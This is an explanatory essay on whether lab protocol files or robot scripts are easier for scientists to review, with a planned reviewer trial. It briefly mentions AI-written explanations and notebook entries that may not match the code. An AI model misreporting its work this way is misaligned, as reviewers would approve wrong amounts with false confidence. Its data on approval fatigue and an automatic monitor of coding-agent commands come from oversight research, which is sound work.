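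The design also checks the file against the laboratory's equipment twice. Before anything runs, the compiler compares the file with what the equipment can do. During the run, the software consults a central record of each device's current state. It would heat to 80 °C, for example, only if the heater is free, the temperature is within its safe range and its calibration is still valid. This second check can catch problems the reviewer couldn't have known about when approving the file, such as a heater that has since gone out of calibration.

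Yang and colleagues rebuilt an existing battery laboratory in this way and ran a real conductivity experiment in it. This shows that the design can work in one laboratory, whose builders also wrote the software. Their claim that the same file can serve other laboratories needs to be tested in a laboratory they didn't build.

The language may be less readable than XDL for a reviewer. In one example, a long string of bytes for a pump becomes `pump_2.dispense: {flow_rate: 4, volume: 0.7}`. This is a great improvement for a programmer, but the units are missing, and a chemist would need another document to find out which liquid pump 2 holds. An XDL line that adds red cabbage solution to a beaker names the liquid. The reviewer would therefore prefer a file at the level of XDL, with the laboratory's state checks underneath it.

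Checking the current state can also make it harder to know in advance what will run. If the software schedules work around whichever devices are free, the same file can run its steps in a different order or with a longer wait on different days. This is harmless for dye in water, but for a colour that fades within minutes, the file has to set a maximum wait.

### What to freeze at approval

An approval should identify everything that determines the commands, and for a compiler with fixed rules this is a short list:

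- the protocol file
- the version of the compiler, including its rules and default values
- the description of the platform, such as the Chemputer's graph or the plate layout that the user draws for Choi and colleagues' robot

Compiling a file doesn't move the robot, so the laboratory can also compile it before the approval and store the resulting commands. Just before the run, the laboratory compiles the file again and compares the two sets of commands. If they are identical, the approval still holds; otherwise, the software can show the reviewer the lines that changed. This comparison would catch a changed compiler default even if nobody had recorded the new compiler version.

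The method fails for code that a language model writes, because the same model can write different code for the same file on another day. ProtoPilot's output may change even if the underlying model doesn't, because its library of advice changes with use. The laboratory therefore has to freeze the code itself. A person, or at least a program with fixed rules, must compare the code with the protocol file, and the robot should then run exactly that code. For a motion planner, the laboratory freezes the limits and records the movements.

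The scientist has to look again if a change may have affected the experiment, and a machine specialist can handle all other changes.

| Change after approval | Who should look again |
|---|---|
| A value in the protocol file, including one that a repair loop changed | The scientist |
| A new compiler version that produces identical commands | Nobody |
| A new compiler version that produces different commands | The machine specialist, and the scientist if an amount, an order or a condition differs |
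| The default stirring speed rises from 200 to 600 rpm | The scientist, if the file leaves the speed blank |
| The baking soda moves to another position, and the platform description changes with it | Whoever loads the bench |
| A different robot, or a replacement pump of another size | The machine specialist, after a trial with water |
| An update to the software inside a device | The machine specialist, after a trial with water |
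| A new batch of red cabbage solution | The scientist, if the strength of the colour matters |

A comparison of commands can't detect the last two changes. Yang and colleagues point out that a small change in hardware, a device's internal software or the laboratory's set-up can alter what an identical script does. For example, a pump may deliver slightly less liquid in response to the same command. The trial with water reveals this if someone weighs the water dispensed, and colouring the water also lets them see whether any went into the wrong well.

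## Is a protocol file faster and safer to review than robot code?

No published study appears to have compared how long people take to review the same experiment as a protocol file and as robot code, and which errors they catch in each. Machi and colleagues, who built an interface for correcting XDL files, scored the files but not the reviewers. Li and colleagues' comparison of laboratory systems covers whether each system has "auditable intermediate artifacts", files that a person could inspect between the protocol and the machine, but not whether people find mistakes in them. In the user study in *ORGANA*, chemists spent an average of 17.65 minutes on a workflow in the style of CLAIRify, but that figure covers all their interaction with the system, not just reading a file.

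The remaining evidence is indirect. Software engineers have tested how well people understand specialized languages in other fields, and recent data cover how people approve the actions of AI agents. The amount of text a reviewer has to read, however, can be counted directly.

### Dye in 17 wells

Suppose a biologist wants 100 µL of blue dye in 17 wells of a 96-well plate: all of row A and the first five wells of row B. A script for an Opentrons OT-2 could look like this:

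```python
metadata = {"apiLevel": "2.13"}

def run(protocol):
    tips = protocol.load_labware("opentrons_96_tiprack_300ul", 1)
    dye = protocol.load_labware("opentrons_24_tuberack_nest_2ml_snapcap", 2)
    plate = protocol.load_labware("corning_96_wellplate_360ul_flat", 3)
    pipette = protocol.load_instrument("p300_single_gen2", "right", tip_racks=[tips])
    wells = plate.rows()[0] + plate.rows()[1][:5]
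    pipette.transfer(100, dye["A1"], wells)
```

The last line stands for 17 separate transfers. Written out as commands, with one pipette tip for the whole job, the experiment begins and ends like this:

```
pick up tip        tip rack A1
draw 100 µL        dye tube A1
dispense 100 µL    plate A1
draw 100 µL        dye tube A1
dispense 100 µL    plate A2
...
dispense 100 µL    plate B5
drop tip           waste
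```

The Autoprotocol file below also leaves out the middle, this time 14 transfers.

```json
{
  "refs": {
    "dye_tube": {
      "id": "ct1dye0002",
      "store": { "where": "cold_4" }
    },
    "plate": {
      "id": "ct1pla0001",
      "store": { "where": "cold_4" }
    }
  },
  "instructions": [
    {
      "op": "pipette",
      "groups": [
        {
          "transfer": [
            { "from": "dye_tube/0", "to": "plate/0", "volume": "100.0:microliter" },
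            { "from": "dye_tube/0", "to": "plate/1", "volume": "100.0:microliter" },
            ...
            { "from": "dye_tube/0", "to": "plate/16", "volume": "100.0:microliter" }
          ]
        }
      ]
    }
  ]
}
```

The table shows how many non-blank lines each complete version has and how many values a reviewer would have to check, counting every number, position, container type and setting. The second row is for the short Python program, with a loop, that would write the Autoprotocol file.

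| Version | Lines | Values to check |
|---|---|---|
| Autoprotocol file | 40 | 55 |
| Python program that writes the Autoprotocol file | 6 | 9 |
| Opentrons script | 8 | 14 |
| Expanded command list | 36 | 70 |

The Autoprotocol file is no shorter than the command list, and with each value on its own line it would run to 108 lines. The two Python programs are short because one instruction can cover many wells, and a LabOP file would be much closer to their length for the same reason. So a protocol language saves a lot of length only in comparison with the machine's commands. One washing step that a rule engine expands into 34 commands would also fit on one line of Python, if somebody had written a good function for it.

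Short text can still be hard to check. Nine of the script's 14 values describe the machine, such as the pipette model and the slot for the plate, and a specialist could check these once for many experiments. The other five describe the experiment, and reading them requires some knowledge of Python. Rows are numbered from zero, so `plate.rows()[1][:5]` means the first five wells of row B. The volume is written as 100, with no unit, so the reader has to know that the Opentrons library uses microlitres, whereas the Autoprotocol file gives the unit every time.

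Suppose the author had chosen the wells with `plate.wells()[:17]`, which looks simpler. The Opentrons library counts wells down the columns, so this picks columns 1 and 2 and well A3. Twelve of the 17 wells would be wrong, but the script would run without an error. Taking the first 17 wells would work in Autoprotocol, which counts along the rows. A biologist who has never programmed would have a fair chance of catching the mistake in the command list, where the second dispense would go to B1 instead of A2, but very little chance of catching it in the script.

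### Experiments with other specialized languages

Protocol languages are domain-specific languages, each designed for one kind of task, unlike general-purpose languages such as Python and C++. Several controlled experiments have compared the two types, and three of them are similar enough to protocol review to be useful here.

| Experiment | Participants | Specialized language and its rival | Task | Correct answers |
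|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosar and colleagues | 35 computer science students | XAML and C# Forms | Questions about reading and changing programs | 64% and 43% on average |
| Johanson | 36 researchers, mostly marine biologists and ecologists | Sprat Ecosystem DSL and C++ | Writing parts of an ecosystem simulation | 92% and 57% on average |
| Heltweg and colleagues | 57 master's students, mostly in data-related subjects | Jayvee and Python | Putting the steps of a program in order | 100% and 92% (medians) |

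Kosar, Oliveira and colleagues tested how well student programmers understood descriptions of windows, buttons and text fields in *Comparing General-Purpose and Domain-Specific Languages* (2010). The descriptions were written in XAML, a specialized language that uses XML as XDL does, and in C# Forms, a library for a general-purpose language. Each participant worked with both, and the questionnaires took more than three hours on average. Participants scored 21 percentage points higher with XAML, even though they rated their knowledge of it at 1 out of 5 and of C# Forms at 4. That is a large effect, about 0.9 standard deviations of the differences between each participant's two scores.

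The average covers 11 kinds of question, some more relevant to review than others, and XAML did better on ten. It led by 65% to 36% when students had to choose the program that produces a stated result, which resembles comparing a file with a request. Its biggest lead, 80% to 29%, came when students had to add something to a program, which a reviewer rarely does. Students also recognized valid syntax more often in XAML (73% against 49%), but a verifier checks syntax before a person reads the file.

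The exception was a question that asked students to pick out statements that were valid but made no sense. They got 35% right in XAML and 39% in C#, a difference of two or three answers. Of all the tasks in these experiments, this is the closest to finding a semantic error, and the specialized language gave no advantage. Kosar and colleagues suggest that the students' experience with C# helped them and that the question was hard in both languages. Both explanations are plausible, and a chemist new to XDL would be in the same position as the students.

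In a later replication by members of the same group, each programmer used only one of the two kinds of language, along with the usual editing software. Programmers again did better with the specialized languages. Wilson (2021), in *Program Comprehension of Domain-Specific and General-Purpose Languages*, reviews that replication and thinks the burden of proof now lies with people who doubt the benefit. But he also points out that nobody has compared well-designed specialized languages with badly designed ones, and that "there are certainly lots of the latter". Autoprotocol's numbering of wells from 0 to 95 may be an example of bad design.

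In *Model-Driven Software Engineering for Computational Science Applied to a Marine Ecosystem Model*, Johanson (2016) built a small language for describing simulations of fish stocks and tested it with scientists in an online survey. They entered parameters for a made-up ecosystem and specified which data the simulation should record, once in his language and once in C++, in random order. With his language, they scored 0.86 standard deviations higher on correctness than with C++. They also worked faster, and their score for correct work per minute was nearly three times as high.

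Johanson and Hasselbring (2018), in *Empirical Evaluation of a Domain-Specific Language for High-Performance Marine Ecosystem Simulation*, stress that the participants were professionals from the field, not computing students. Two-thirds were PhD students, who are also likely to review protocols in a real laboratory. The comparison with C++ is less helpful because only 12 of the 36 participants had ever used C or C++, while 25 had used R, a language for statistics. They also had to convert some units by hand in C++, which the specialized language did automatically. A script in a familiar language, with clear units, would have been a stronger baseline.

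Johanson was surprised that his language improved correctness less for recording data than for entering parameters (0.65 standard deviations against 0.81), because it had more to offer for recording. He concludes that a language can help people express a solution but cannot find it for them. Similarly, XDL can make it obvious that a file has no stirring step between two additions, but the reader still has to know whether the mixture needs one.

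The most recent of the three, *Can a domain-specific language improve program structure comprehension of data pipelines?* (Heltweg, Schwarz and Riehle, 2025), compared Jayvee, which the researchers' own group develops, with Python using Pandas, a popular library for tables. In each language, participants read a program that downloads, cleans and saves a table of data, then dragged descriptions of its steps to put them in the right order. They were more often correct with Jayvee. A random Jayvee score is better than a random Python score about 67% of the time, counting ties as half. Participants were no faster with Jayvee, taking about 252 seconds compared with 234 for Python, and they found the two equally difficult.

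Jayvee's code was longer than the Python in this experiment, so brevity cannot explain the result. Participants mentioned Jayvee's fixed structure and the overview at the top, which names the steps before giving details. An XDL file has a similar structure, with short steps under lists of hardware and reagents. This suggests that a fixed vocabulary and layout may help a reviewer even when they don't make the code shorter, and that better review may not be quicker.

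None of these experiments asked participants to approve a program containing a planted error. The results make it fairly likely that a chemist would understand an XDL file better than an equivalent script after the same amount of training. They provide much less evidence about whether the chemist would notice 4 g in the file when the request was for 0.4 g, because that depends more on careful comparison than on understanding the language.

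### Approving out of habit

Even if a protocol file is easy to understand, a reviewer can approve it without reading it. The best recent data on this come from programmers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file, and until August 2026 it did so by default on every plan. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who have received many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

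Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Auto mode, a program that judges each command in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

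These numbers come from a company that was explaining why it had made auto mode the default. The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and they worked in a test environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. A chemist responsible for a reactor would probably be more careful. But the artificial setting does less to explain the drop over a session, because that comparison is within the same experiment. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that constant approval requests do not produce safe behaviour, but notes that auto mode would still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

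The most useful result for laboratories may be that the testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. So a person who approves out of habit catches very little of what a good automatic check misses. The experiment did not measure whether people review even less carefully after a verifier reports no problems, and nobody seems to have tested this with protocol files.

Anthropic found that users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A user may reject a plan that contains no error because they prefer another approach. Still, people evidently engage more with a plan than with a single command. A protocol file resembles a plan because it covers the whole experiment in terms the reviewer cares about. This supports asking a scientist to approve one file before the run instead of 17 transfers during it, though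 the same argument would apply to one well-written script.

### Reasons to stay with Python

Many scientists already know some Python, while very few know XDL. Kosar and colleagues' results suggest that familiarity matters less than one might expect, since students did better with a language that was new to them. But that advantage disappeared on the question about senseless statements, which most resembles review. It is also unclear how many bench scientists know Python well. In 2015, only 9 of Johanson's 36 participants named it among the languages they had used, though the number would probably be higher today.

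A short, tidy file may also invite skimming. A reviewer can see that the 55 values in the Autoprotocol file will take effort to check, whereas a file with six steps may look fine at a glance. There is no direct evidence for this. Anthropic's testers became less careful as the number of requests grew, which is a different matter from the length of each request. A laboratory that runs many similar experiments would have that problem whichever language it used.

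Language models may be the strongest reason to do without a protocol language. A current model can explain a script line by line, and would probably point out that `plate.wells()[:17]` runs down the columns. There is also some evidence that added explanations help people read ordinary code. In a controlled experiment, *Providing Information About Implemented Algorithms Improves Program Comprehension* (2025) found that participants understood code better when labels named the algorithms in it. If a few labels on a Python script give a reviewer most of what a new language would, the laboratory can skip writing a compiler.

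But like GPT-5's notebook entries, such an explanation may not match the code. If the script specifies 4 g and the explanation gives the 0.4 g from the request, the reviewer will approve the wrong amount with more confidence than without the explanation.

A reviewer can also see some errors in robot code that a protocol file leaves out. *AEGIS* (2026), which describes a system that checks liquid-handler scripts, gives examples of mistakes that a laboratory scientist would look for even in a script that runs without error messages. One is using the same tip for a DNA sample and for the control well that must stay free of DNA. Another is forgetting to mix after each step of a serial dilution, in which each well receives some of the liquid from the one before. The OT-2 script above uses one tip for all 17 wells because that is the default for its `transfer` function. This is harmless if the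 wells are empty, but not if they already hold different samples.

### A trial that would settle it

A direct test would need only reviewers and a set of experiments in two forms, with no laboratory work. The researchers would write, say, 12 harmless experiments with dye, water, baking soda and red cabbage solution, each as a protocol file and as a well-written Python script. Needless repetition in the scripts would bias the comparison toward the protocol files. Every version would have to pass its automatic checks, because a verifier or simulator would already catch any version that failed.

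Each reviewer would see six experiments as files and six as scripts, and never the same experiment twice. The researchers would vary which experiments appear in which form, and whether files or scripts come first. Because people differ so much in skill, this crossed design compares each reviewer's performance on files with their own performance on scripts, as in Heltweg and colleagues' experiment. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021) cites a catalogue of 39 factors that can influence such studies. If some of them were left uncontrolled, researchers could mistake a difference between reviewers for a difference between languages.

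The reviewers should be chemists and biologists, and the researchers should record how well each one knows Python. Every reviewer would get the same amount of practice with both forms and would see the original request next to each file or script. They would either approve the experiment or mark what is wrong and where. In each set of six experiments, four would contain one planted error each. The other two would be correct, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would score 100%. The reviewers would not know how many experiments contained errors.

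The choice of errors needs the most care because it could predetermine the result. Li and colleagues' four categories (missing steps, vague instructions, wrong values or materials, and inconsistent steps) are a good start.

A vague instruction is hard to plant in a script that has to run, so this trial would replace it with a specific number that has no basis in the request. The errors that *AEGIS* describes, such as reusing a tip, often appear only in the script. The researchers should include them but report them separately, since they show what a reviewer would miss by reading the protocol file instead. That separate group should also include mistakes like `plate.wells()[:17]`, which exist only in code.

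The researchers would also include a report stating that software found no errors with half of the experiments in each form, to see whether a clean report makes people less careful. A third form, the script with a language model's explanation, would test the strongest alternative to protocol languages. Some of the explanations should contain errors that a model might really make.

The main outcomes are the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, the share of correct experiments that they reject, and the time per review. Software can start timing when the reviewer reveals the text, as Heltweg and colleagues did, and stop when the reviewer submits a decision. Time and detection should stay separate. Johanson divided correctness by time to measure efficiency, which makes sense for programming. In a safety review, that measure would rank a person who catches half the errors in two minutes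 above one who catches all of them in five.

The number of reviewers depends on how big a difference the trial should be able to detect. Suppose that people catch 60% of errors in scripts and 80% in protocol files. With the usual standards (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of finding a real difference), the number of error judgements needed for each form is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, [\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.24 + 0.16)}{0.04} \approx 78$$

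where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two detection rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two standards. A slightly stricter formula gives 82, so about 80 is a reasonable target. An error judgement here means one person's chance to catch one planted error.

The formula assumes that the judgements are independent, as if 80 different people each looked at one error. In the trial, each person judges four errors in each form, and a careful person will tend to catch all four. The standard correction multiplies the number by

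$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

where *m* is the number of judgements per person and *ρ* measures how alike one person's judgements are, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (all caught or all missed). With *m* = 4 and a *ρ* of 0.2, which is only a guess, the factor is 1.6. The trial would then need 128 judgements for each form, or 32 reviewers instead of 20. This is a cautious estimate, because comparing people with themselves recovers some of the loss. Adding more errors per person would help less than adding people, and the errors should also differ, since 128 judgements of the same four mistakes would say little about a fifth.

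A university department could recruit 32 reviewers, but detecting a smaller difference would take many more. Telling 70% from 80% would require about 290 independent judgements per form, or 116 reviewers after the same correction. A trial with 32 reviewers that found no difference could not rule out one of that size.

Even in a well-run trial, volunteers who know they are looking for errors and review 12 experiments in an afternoon are more alert than somebody approving the fiftieth similar file of the month. To measure routine review, a laboratory could occasionally slip a faulty file or script into the normal queue, with software that stops it after approval so that it never reaches the robot. Over a few months, this would show whether detection falls with routine, as it did for Anthropic's testers, and whether it falls more slowly for protocol files or for scripts.
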